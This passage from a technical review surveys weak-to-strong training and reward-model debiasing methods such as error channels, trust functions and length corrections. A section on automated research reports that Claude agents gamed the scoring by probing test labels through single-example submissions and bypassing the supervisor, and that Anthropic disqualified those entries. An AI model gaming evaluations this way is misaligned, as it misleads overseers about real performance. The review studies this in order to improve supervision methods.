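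When the supervisor had learned from the skewed sample, most of the benefit came from selecting the pictures the student was confident about. Using all the pictures lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 points, while going back to ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by 0.5 to 1.0. The student tended to be unsure about unusual pictures, such as a waterbird on land, so the selection removed many of the pictures that a supervisor relying on the background is likely to mislabel.

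A product of experts with a bias-only model for the background would give the most influence to unusual pictures, where the background is misleading. This helps when their labels are correct, because the student can learn from them not to rely on the background. But a supervisor that follows the background often mislabels these pictures, so dropping them is safer. Choosing which pictures to drop by the student's confidence doesn't require anyone to identify the background as the cause, but it does depend on the student being less sure of unusual pictures than of typical ones.

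### An error channel found by Claude agents

In April 2026, Anthropic published the results of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents that searched for better weak-to-strong methods. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the technical details. The agents worked in separate computing environments but shared their findings and code. They could propose any method, train models and submit predictions for scoring. The search took about 800 agent-hours over five days and cost roughly $18,000.

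The main task was to decide which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The supervisor was a Qwen1.5 chat model and the student was a Qwen3 base model, which had no training as a chatbot. The human researchers tuned four earlier methods: training on all weak labels, training on the confident ones, drawing labels from the student without supervision, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor. The best reached a PGR of 0.23, and the agents' best reached 0.97. Wen and colleagues describe five other methods that the agents found:

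| Method | Treatment of the weak labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency search | Discounts labels that conflict with a direction in the student's activations, then rewards answers that don't depend on the order of the pair | 0.93 |
| Error channel | Replaces each label with an estimated probability of the truth | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Keeps the half of the labels that best fits the student's activations | 0.75 |
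| Two-phase curriculum | Trains on the confident half first, then on everything | 0.68 |
| Learnability | Softens labels that the student doesn't learn from | 0.62 |

The error channel is the only one of the five that models the supervisor's mistakes explicitly. It works as follows:

1. **Ask the untrained student.** Show the base model each pair with several differently worded prompts and in both orders. Each time, record how strongly it favours the first answer, as the log-probability of that answer minus the log-probability of the second. Three prompts and two orders give six such margins, which together give a prior probability π that the first answer is better.
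2. **Collect features.** For each pair, take the supervisor's confidence, the average margin, how much the margins vary, and whether the base model and the supervisor agree.
3. **Fit the channel.** Let *a*(*x*) be the chance that the supervisor picks the first answer when it really is better, and *f*(*x*) the chance that it picks the first answer when the second is better. Each is a logistic function of the features. Choose the weights that make the observed labels most probable, using
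$$P(\text{picks first} \mid x) = a(x)\,\pi(x) + f(x)\,\bigl(1-\pi(x)\bigr).$$
4. **Compute new labels.** Combine the prior with the supervisor's label by Bayes' rule. Then sharpen the confident results and soften the uncertain ones.
5. **Train and repeat.** Fine-tune the student on the new labels, use its predictions to refit the channel, and recompute the labels. Do this twice.
6. **Discard the channel** and use the student alone.

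A new label differs from the supervisor's when the base model clearly favours the other answer and the channel estimates that the supervisor is unreliable on such pairs.

The theory of error channels shows that weak labels alone can't determine the error rates, so this method gets the missing information from the base model's prior. For example, suppose the supervisor picks the longer answer in 73% of a group of pairs, and the channel can treat that group separately but must give the supervisor the same accuracy whichever answer is better. If the base model gives the longer answer a 0.7 probability of being better, the best fit is a supervisor that is always right. If that probability is 0.3, the best fit is one that is always wrong. The channel therefore corrects a length bias only if the student doesn't share it. None of the listed features measures length, so in practice the channel could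 only pick up the bias through confidence and disagreement.

In the pseudocode, one of the features used to predict the supervisor's label is whether the base model agrees with that label, which can't be computed without already knowing the label. A very flexible channel could use this feature to predict every label regardless of which answer is better, and the new labels would then repeat the base model's predictions. A logistic function that adds up the features can't exploit this fully, but it may do so in part, in which case some of the 0.78 would come from ignoring the supervisor.

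The consistency search depends on the student in a similar way. Rewarding consistency corrects a judge that is swayed by the order of the answers, because its verdict changes when the order does. A judge that always prefers the longer answer gives the same verdict in both orders, so rewarding consistency doesn't remove that preference.

### Unlimited scoring and reward hacking

Wen and colleagues removed the true labels from the agents' working environments, but let them submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. They acknowledge that this effectively made the test set a validation set. Choosing the best of many attempts raises the score even when all are equally good. For example, if a supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and a student scores 70% on a test with 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the student's accuracy is about 1.4 points, or 0.07 in PGR. The PGR of the best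 of 100 equally good students with independent errors would be about 0.18 too high.

Luck of that size wouldn't explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.78, though it could explain much of the difference between some neighbouring methods in the table. Repeated selection could also pass information about the test labels into later models, because some agents trained models with many random seeds, kept the one that scored best and used it to train the next generation.

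The agents also exploited the task in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- They changed the prediction for a single test example and watched whether the PGR rose, which revealed its true label. They did this for the five examples they were least sure about.
- On mathematics problems, they found that the most frequent answer was often correct and had the student choose it, without using the supervisor.
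- On programming problems, they ran the code against tests, or worked out which model had written a solution and how often that model was right.

Anthropic detected these entries and disqualified them. Limiting submissions stopped the hacks only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. With a more practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

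The chat test included pairs from two datasets that the models hadn't trained on, but the agents also received scores for those pairs, so moving the methods to other tasks is a better check. With its settings retuned but its steps unchanged, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. Another highly ranked method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on programming, where the student's answers before training were much less accurate.

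These methods train without true labels, although the search for them used true labels. If nobody can check a supervisor's errors, a user would have to rely on the methods transferring to that supervisor.

### The production test

Anthropic then tried one method at a much larger scale, on Claude Sonnet 4 with data on which chat answers people find helpful. The announcement calls it the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the error channel, which had scored 0.78. The best configuration raised the held-out evaluation score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

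They attribute this to the base model's margins, which were too small to correct many labels. By Bayes' rule, if the supervisor is right 70% of the time whichever answer is better, the base model's prior must give the other answer a probability above 70% before the new label differs from the supervisor's. A base model whose probabilities stay near 0.5 never reaches that threshold, so the new labels are only less confident copies of the old ones.

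Wen and colleagues suspect that they prompted the base model the wrong way. They had it choose between "A" and "B" with a single token, and letting it reason first might have produced clearer preferences, but this remains untested. The evidence on the error channel so far is one strong result on small models, which came from a search guided by the test set, and one null result in production.

### Learning from true labels which weak labels to trust

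With some true labels, one can train a model to recognise the supervisor's mistakes. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, do this with the supervisor's own activations:

1. Run the supervisor on a dataset with true labels, and mark each of its answers as right or wrong.
2. Train a small neural network to predict this from the supervisor's last-layer activations at the final token of its answer.
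3. Apply the network to the supervisor's answers on a new dataset without true labels.
4. Train the student only on the answers with the highest scores.

The source data can be easier or more plentiful than the target data. For general knowledge, the trust function was trained on one multiple-choice test and selected labels on five others. For mathematics, it was trained on easier problems than those it was applied to. For chess, it was trained on one part of a puzzle collection and selected from another. The table shows accuracy in percent for students whose supervisors had between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Within each row, all trained students had the same number of training examples.

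| Task and student | Untrained | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2-13B | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

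Uzunoğlu and colleagues use the untrained student's score as the baseline for recovery, instead of the supervisor's. This is a harder standard than PGR when the student is already good. In the first row, the supervisor scored 43.1%, so the untrained student would already have a PGR of 0.81. Training on random weak labels would raise that to 0.83, and training on trusted ones would raise it to 0.99. On the measure Uzunoğlu and colleagues use, the same two results are 12% and 96%.

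The gains vary by domain. In general knowledge, a statistical test showed that six of eight students trained on trusted labels did as well as or better than students trained on true labels. In mathematics, training on random weak labels already produced most of the improvement. In chess, the largest OLMo2 student scored 13 points lower with trusted labels than with true labels.

The largest Qwen student did better on trusted chess labels than on true ones mostly because of which puzzles it saw, not because errors had been removed. The trust function tended to select easier puzzles, and about 95% of the moves it kept matched the recorded solution. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the same puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the recorded solutions, the student scored 43.6%, almost as high as with the supervisor's moves and well above the 39.9% for true labels on random puzzles.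 Difficulty alone doesn't explain the advantage, since random puzzles of matching difficulty gave only 35.9%. Many of the supposed errors were also good moves, and a chess program often rated them above the recorded solution.

They also trained a chain of models, each supervising the next larger one. The final 14-billion-parameter student reached 48.2%, compared with 44.1% when the smallest model supervised it directly. Burns and colleagues had found similar benefits from intermediate models on chess, but only small ones on language tasks and none on preference data.

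To decide how many labels to keep, one can use a small set of true labels from the target task. Among *n* such examples above some trust score, let *r* be the share of weak labels that are wrong. For a score fixed in advance, the true error rate is at most

$$r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. With 500 examples and δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.055, so guaranteeing an error rate below 10% requires an observed rate of at most 4.5%. In their example, a 10% limit left 16% of the weak labels.

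A trust function can be used without naming the bias, but the labelled source data must contain the same kinds of mistakes as the target data. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that the functions transferred between datasets with the same format and performed worse when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess.

Filtering can also introduce errors. Suppose a grader marks 100 long essays, half of them good, and passes 45 of the good ones and 35 of the weak ones. Then 56% of the 80 passes and 75% of the 20 fails are right. If the trust function can detect length but not quality, and keeps only labels with at least a 70% chance of being right, it drops every pass and keeps every fail. The student then learns to fail all long essays, including the good half. Keeping the passes with a lower weight, or replacing both kinds of label with probabilities as an error channel does, would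 avoid this.

### Agreement among supervisors

*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) selects labels by how much several supervisors agree. The student is a process reward model, which scores each step of a chain of reasoning. The questions are about how switching off one gene affects another. Six automatic labellers judge each step, and the majority judgement becomes the label. Three of the labellers are the same language model given different background information. The other three are models that continue the reasoning from that step and judge it by how often it leads to the right final answer.

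They then calculate two kinds of consensus. Self-consensus is 1 minus the variance of the six judgements, so it is 1 when all agree, 0.86 when one dissents and 0.75 when they split evenly. Neighbourhood consensus is the average self-consensus of the 20 most similar steps, which can be restricted to steps about related genes. Dividing the steps into high and low on each measure gives four groups. The selection favours chains of reasoning that make the four groups more equal in size, and a second technique leaves some groups out of the loss.

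Chan and colleagues tested the student by having another model write eight solutions to each question and letting the student choose the best. On a type of cell absent from the training data, a student trained on 100,000 selected chains had an F1 score of about 64.5, compared with 64.0 for one trained on all 351,000. A third student, trained on all the chains but only on the 62% of step labels with high consensus of both kinds, scored about 64. The researchers conclude that training on selected data works better than training on everything. However, the half-point advantage is small, and it reversed when a different model wrote the solutions. The student trained on the full set then scored 70.6, and those trained on the two selected sets scored 68.4 and 69.7. On a separate task about genetic variants, the students trained on selected sets were ahead by about 1.5 points.

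Chan and colleagues' experiment is only loosely weak-to-strong, because the judging model has 32 billion parameters and the student has 4 billion. All six labellers also use the true final answer, which would be unavailable where nobody can check the result. The paper doesn't report a PGR.

An error that all the labellers share looks like reliable agreement, as it does in Dawid and Skene's method, so it ends up in the most trusted group. Three of the six labellers are the same model with different prompts, which makes shared errors more likely.

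### Different assumptions about the error

The next table compares when each method doubts a label and which true answers it uses, apart from those needed to choose its settings.

| Method | A label is doubtful when | True answers used |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence loss | it contradicts the student's current answer | none |
| Generalised cross-entropy | the student finds it improbable | none |
| Reverse cross-entropy | the supervisor is unsure | none |
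| Retraining on confident examples | the student is unsure after training | none |
| Error channel | the base model disagrees and the supervisor seems unreliable on similar pairs | none |
| Trust function | the supervisor's activations resemble those behind known mistakes | a labelled source dataset |
| Double consensus | the labellers disagree on it or on similar steps | the final answers |

None of these experiments tests a product of experts with a bias-only model. The error channel comes closest, since it trains a separate model of the supervisor's mistakes and then discards it. It does multiply probabilities, but for a different purpose. When the supervisor picks the first answer, the log-odds of the new label before any sharpening are

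$$\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \ln\frac{a}{f} .$$

An error model uses the supervisor's label as evidence about the truth, weighted according to its estimated reliability. The product confidence loss also combines the supervisor's prediction with the student's, but gives it a fixed weight. In a product of experts, by contrast, the bias-only model accounts for the part of the label that the student shouldn't learn.

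The two methods therefore require different information. The error channel can work without anyone naming the bias if the student's untrained answers are good enough to expose the supervisor's mistakes. A bias-only model for length can work even if the student shares the preference for long answers, but someone has to identify length as the problem and separate its undeserved effect from its deserved one.

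## Removing length and style bias from human preference data

Research on preference data uses a product of experts with a bias-only model to learn from labels that are systematically wrong. The earlier experiments studied the method and such labels separately. Here the supervisors are people choosing between two chatbot answers, and the bias researchers most often try to remove is a preference for long answers.

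### Adding a length term to the reward

Developers often turn people's choices into a reward model before they train a chatbot on them. A reward model is a language model that gives each answer a score, and the chatbot then learns to write answers that score highly. Under the usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 equal the difference between their scores:

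$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

A difference of 1 means people choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. Training minimises the cross-entropy, −ln σ(*r* of the chosen answer − *r* of the rejected one).

Now suppose the score is the sum of a quality score *q*, which depends on the text, and a length score ℓ, which depends only on the number of words. With Δ for the difference between the two answers,

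$$\sigma(\Delta q + \Delta \ell) = \frac{\sigma(\Delta q)\,\sigma(\Delta \ell)}{\sigma(\Delta q)\,\sigma(\Delta \ell) + \sigma(-\Delta q)\,\sigma(-\Delta \ell)} .$$

The right-hand side is a product of experts with two classes, "the first answer is better" and "the second answer is better". Adding a length term during training and dropping it afterwards therefore applies Clark and colleagues' method to pairs of answers.

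For example, if people choose the longer of two equally good answers 73% of the time, a length term that scores the longer answer 1 higher accounts for the whole preference. The pushes towards and away from length then cancel, as they did for the word "not".

*Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) uses a simple length term in the training loss, a coefficient times the answer's length. A length penalty is a cruder method that subtracts a fixed amount per word from a finished reward model's score, and someone has to choose that amount.

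### A small bias-only reward model

In 2023, Shen, Zheng and colleagues, in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained a reward model this way on Anthropic's HH dataset, which contains people's choices of the more helpful or less harmful answer. The main reward model had 7 billion parameters, and the bias-only model had 560 million. The bias-only model read the whole answer instead of receiving its length as a number, so Shen and colleagues needed some way of keeping it from learning what makes an answer good. They used three:

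- The model was small, which limits how much it can learn.
- It had a higher learning rate, because they expected this to favour coarse patterns. The text says the rate was typically three times the main model's, but the listed settings differ by a factor of only 1.6.
- They added random noise to the numbers that represent each word. This blurs the meaning but leaves the number of words unchanged.

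Shen and colleagues trained both models together on the product's loss, then discarded the bias-only model and used the main one to train chatbots by reinforcement learning.

One chatbot's answers became 34% longer during reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model, but 14% longer with the product-trained one. Across three chatbots and two datasets, product training prevented 51 to 70% of the lengthening. Counting ties as half, human judges preferred the resulting answers to those from ordinary reinforcement learning in 57% of comparisons, and GPT-4 did so in 60%. Human judges preferred them to the same chatbot's answers before any reinforcement learning in only 54%. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the human evaluation used a limited number of samples.

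The shorter answers don't prove that the bias-only model captured only length. In tests with models of four sizes, its accuracy at predicting people's choices was always within 1 percentage point of the main model's. At the largest size, 7.1 billion parameters, the bias-only model scored 66.7% and the main model 67.5%. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the same data in which people chose the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs. A model that always picked the longer answer would get only those pairs right, so length alone can't explain a score of 66.7%.

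Joint training may be responsible. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues gave their bias-only model its own loss, but Shen and colleagues describe only a loss on the product. That loss stays the same if part of the score moves from one model to the other. If each model learned half of the ordinary reward, both would rank every pair as an ordinary reward model does, and discarding one would remove no bias. That didn't fully happen in the experiment, since the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for one model, though only from 0.26 to 0.24 for another.

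The paper's formula also differs from the product above. It takes the logarithm of each model's score, which is impossible for negative scores. Some of the reported averages are negative, so the code presumably did something else.

### Fitting the relation between length and reward

Zhao and colleagues instead gave their bias-only model nothing but the length, and let it learn a curve instead of assuming a straight line. Their method has three stages:

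1. Train an ordinary reward model, which picks up the length bias.
2. Train a small network to predict that model's score from the number of tokens in the answer. It learns to make the correlation between its predictions and the actual scores as large as possible.
3. Train the reward model further on people's choices, with an added penalty for any correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. Every eight steps, training switches between the two models, so the curve follows the bias as it changes.

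The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then became much flatter and in places sloped slightly downwards. A fixed per-token penalty would therefore be too small for short answers or too large for long ones.

In the third stage, Zhao and colleagues' penalty acts directly on the reward and pushes its correlation with the curve towards zero. This differs from a product of experts, in which a length term accounts for part of people's choices. Both approaches remove whatever length predicts, whether or not length caused it.

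Zhao and colleagues compared their method with a length penalty and with ODIN, a 2024 method that splits the reward model's output into two heads, which are final layers that each turn the model's internal activations into a score. One head learns a score that follows length, and the other learns a score that doesn't. ODIN then discards the length head before training the chatbot, according to *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025). Since the two scores are added during training, ODIN is also a product of experts, but its two experts share most of their parameters.

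The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The first two columns of numbers show how often each reward model agreed with people's choices. The last two show a win rate in percent against the model before preference training, then the average answer length in tokens. GPT-4 judged the answers, and the win rates are statistically corrected for its preference for long answers. In best-of-eight selection, the reward model picks the best of eight answers. In preference training, it relabels 8,000 pairs, and a chatbot trains directly on the new labels.

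| Reward model | People chose the longer answer | People chose the shorter answer | Best of eight | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7 | 56.9 | 68.3 / 148 | 58.6 / 254 |
| Length penalty | 79.8 | 59.0 | 69.2 / 144 | 57.7 / 227 |
| Two heads (ODIN) | 78.6 | 59.5 | 71.4 / 115 | 58.9 / 244 |
| Fitted curve | 73.6 | 65.7 | 72.6 / 125 | 62.2 / 174 |

The fitted curve also had the highest win rates with a second model, Gemma2-9B. The uncorrected win rates rose too, by 1.8 to 5.6 points over the ordinary reward model. This is more convincing evidence, because GPT-4 favours long answers and these were shorter. At least some of the length that the ordinary reward model rewarded therefore did not improve the answers, by GPT-4's standard. Zhao and colleagues did not compare their method with Shen and colleagues' product of experts.

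They consider it a good sign that accuracy in the first two columns became more equal, and they are right if length has no real value. But they concede that people may have good reasons to prefer longer answers, for example because a thorough explanation takes more words or the user asked for detail.

### When longer answers are better on average

Suppose each pair contains a long and a short answer. Long answers tend to be more complete, which adds 0.5 to the log-odds that the longer answer is better, but annotators judge as if length added 1.0. In 100 pairs, everything else in the text favours the shorter answer by 0.8, and in another 100 it favours the shorter answer by 0.3. The longer answer is then actually better in about 43 of the first 100 pairs and 55 of the second.

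| Reward model | Credit for length | First 100 pairs | Second 100 pairs | Right choices out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.5 | −0.3, picks shorter | +0.2, picks longer | 112 |
| Ordinary training | 1.0 | +0.2, picks longer | +0.7, picks longer | 98 |
| All effect of length removed | 0 | −0.8, picks shorter | −0.3, picks shorter | 102 |

Removing all the credit for length corrects the annotators' mistake in the first group but creates a new one in the second. Here, it still gets slightly more pairs right than ordinary training. If the correct credit for length were 0.7, though, ordinary training would get 107 pairs right and full removal only 93. The annotators' votes would be the same in both cases, as in Ferrara and colleagues' proof, so a developer can't tell from the votes which case applies.

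Correcting for bias sometimes makes answers worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. In five of them, answer quality fell in at least one reported setting. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) found that suppressing the bias helped on difficult prompts but appeared too restrictive on easy ones, where simple heuristics are often right. One response is to make the credit for length depend on the prompt. As *CoLD* (2025) describes it, the method of Bu and others (2025) separates a length reward from a quality reward and recombines them according to the query. This helps if long answers deserve more credit when the prompt asks for a detailed explanation than when it asks for a date. But it still requires some way to determine how much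 credit length should get for each kind of prompt.

### Data that separate length from quality

Separating the two requires answers whose quality is known without asking the biased annotators, and whose length varies while that quality stays the same. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used such answers from school mathematics, where one can check the final answer. For each problem, they collected a correct solution, an incorrect one of similar length, and a wordier version of the correct one. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the wordier versions 477.

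They then asked whether a reward model prefers the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often when the correct solution is short and when it is long. This avoids having to decide whether the two versions should get the same score. It only requires that extra words never make a correct solution lose to an incorrect one.

All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested failed in one direction or the other. An older one, based on DeBERTa, favoured wordy solutions. Several newer ones penalised them, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong solution to a wordy right one. They attribute this to the newer models' training data, which the models' developers had curated to remove the preference for length. Adding a further length penalty to these newer models would make them worse.

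The same data also provide a correction that requires no retraining. Fein and colleagues average a reward model's internal activations over the wordy correct solutions and subtract the average over the concise ones. This gives a direction that represents wordiness, and they remove it from the activations before the model computes a score:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p .$$

Here *h* is the list of activations and *p* is the direction, scaled to length 1. Because the solutions differ in wordiness but not in correctness, the direction should contain little information about correctness.

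The correction reduced the bias in both kinds of model. When reward models chose among 64 solutions to each new mathematics problem, average accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8%. Accuracy on a general benchmark for reward models fell from 70.1 to 69.3%. For open-ended prompts, Fein and colleagues built a new direction from answers to such prompts, and the length-corrected win rate rose for four of the five models. But nobody has the right verdicts for those prompts, and Fein and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off between length and correctness is harder to measure there.

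The nearest equivalent for open-ended questions is *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025). A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Averaged over the five features, reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39% of cases.

These data separate length from other features, but not fully from quality. In the paper's example, the short answer says that regular exercise reduces stress, and the long one adds that people should exercise for at least 30 minutes a day. Someone could reasonably prefer the long answer for that detail. The human votes also measure only what people prefer, so if people like flattery more than they should, a reward model whose scores match their votes will overrate flattery too.

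### Augmented pairs, flattery and formatting

Bharadwaj and colleagues also used rewriting to correct the reward models. As in the inference experiments with edited sentences, the new examples need labels that don't depend on the biased supervisor:

1. Take a pair from the training data in which neither answer shows the bias.
2. Rewrite the rejected answer to add the bias, for example by padding it.
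3. Keep the original choice as the label, so that the chosen answer now beats a padded version of the worse one.
4. Train the reward model further on these pairs, mixed with ordinary preference data.

The label is right as long as rewriting the worse answer doesn't make it better than the other one. But the biased feature appears only in rejected answers, so training on these pairs makes the reward model penalize it wherever it occurs, including where it improves the answer.

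Training reduced the reward models' disagreement with people by 23 percentage points for vagueness, 17 for jargon and 3 for length, but increased it from 13% to 17% for lists and from 41% to 44% for flattery. The original models had scored lists about as favorably as people did and flattery somewhat less favorably, so training against these features moved the models further from people's choices. A developer could have avoided this by measuring the models first and leaving both features out of the training.

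For flattery, disagreement with human votes may be a poor measure. Fein and colleagues tested for it using questions that have a right answer. They selected those that a reward model got right by itself, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five reward models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24 to 63% of cases. Removing a direction for agreement did not solve the problem, because it also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right. This kind of correction worked much better for biases involving length, position in a list and expressions of doubt.

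Liu, Miao and colleagues reported more success in *BiasReducer* (September 2026) by correcting several features at once. They edit only the weights that turn a reward model's activations into a score. For each named feature, including length, formatting, confidence, flattery and emoji, they find the direction in the activations that varies with it and reduce the weights along that direction. They choose the edit strength that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference data by more than a set amount. For a new dataset, the method ranks the features by their influence on the scores and applies up to four edits, without needing to know which answers people preferred.

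One of their tests uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and includes only pairs in which style favors the answer that people rejected. The edits raised average accuracy across five reward models from 32.8% to 50.8%, compared with 37.6% for a baseline that retrained the models on augmented data. On two other bias tests, the edits raised accuracy by 8.3 and 6.9 points.

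The Arena test can't detect overcorrection, because style misleads in every pair. A reward model that always chose the plainer answer would do very well, just as a model that always answers "not entailment" does well on the misleading half of HANS. The average of 50.8% is also still no better than guessing. The limit on how much accuracy can be lost on ordinary data gives some protection against overcorrection, but that accuracy is measured against people's votes, which may contain the same bias.

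Other methods add to the list of named features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters and counts paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. These features are easy to count, but as with length, the count doesn't measure how much a well-placed list or paragraph break helps the reader.

### Training a chatbot on the corrected reward

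A correction can also look successful until a chatbot is trained on the corrected reward. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning, using three sizes of length penalty with four runs for each. Average length was 204 tokens with no penalty and 170 with the largest, as intended. But accuracy on factual questions without answer options fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. The penalty caused both of these changes, since without it accuracy and confidence were the same as before reinforcement learning.

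One likely reason is that expressions of doubt add words. Fein and colleagues found that reward models already penalize them, with accuracy dropping by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer included one. A length penalty further rewards the chatbot for leaving them out.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, because training pressure moves from the corrected feature to another one. They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a successful correction from substitution or overcorrection, even if the true quality of every test answer is known. The proof holds the reward model, the correction and the test answers fixed and varies only the starting chatbot. Different chatbots write different answers, so the same correction can help one and harm another.

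They also retested a published method that estimates the average reward at each length and subtracts it. With all prompts pooled, the magnitude of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, all four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. The second result matters more because a chatbot only chooses among answers to the same prompt.

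Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward on answers written by chatbots that were selected or trained with it, using at least two starting models, and measuring correctness, length, confidence and flattery together. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reports enough to rule out substitution. A later study by Liu and colleagues comes closer to doing so. They trained two chatbots with one of their edited reward models and had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the answers. For Qwen3-4B, the original reward increased the average length from 274 to 331 words, and the edited one only to 285. Quality, on a scale of 1 to 10, was 4.3 with the original reward and 4.5 with the edited one. For Llama-3.2-3B, quality was 4.0 with both rewards. Flattery fell in both chatbots, but the main results don't include factual accuracy or stated confidence, the two measures that got worse under Lamparth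 and colleagues' length penalty.
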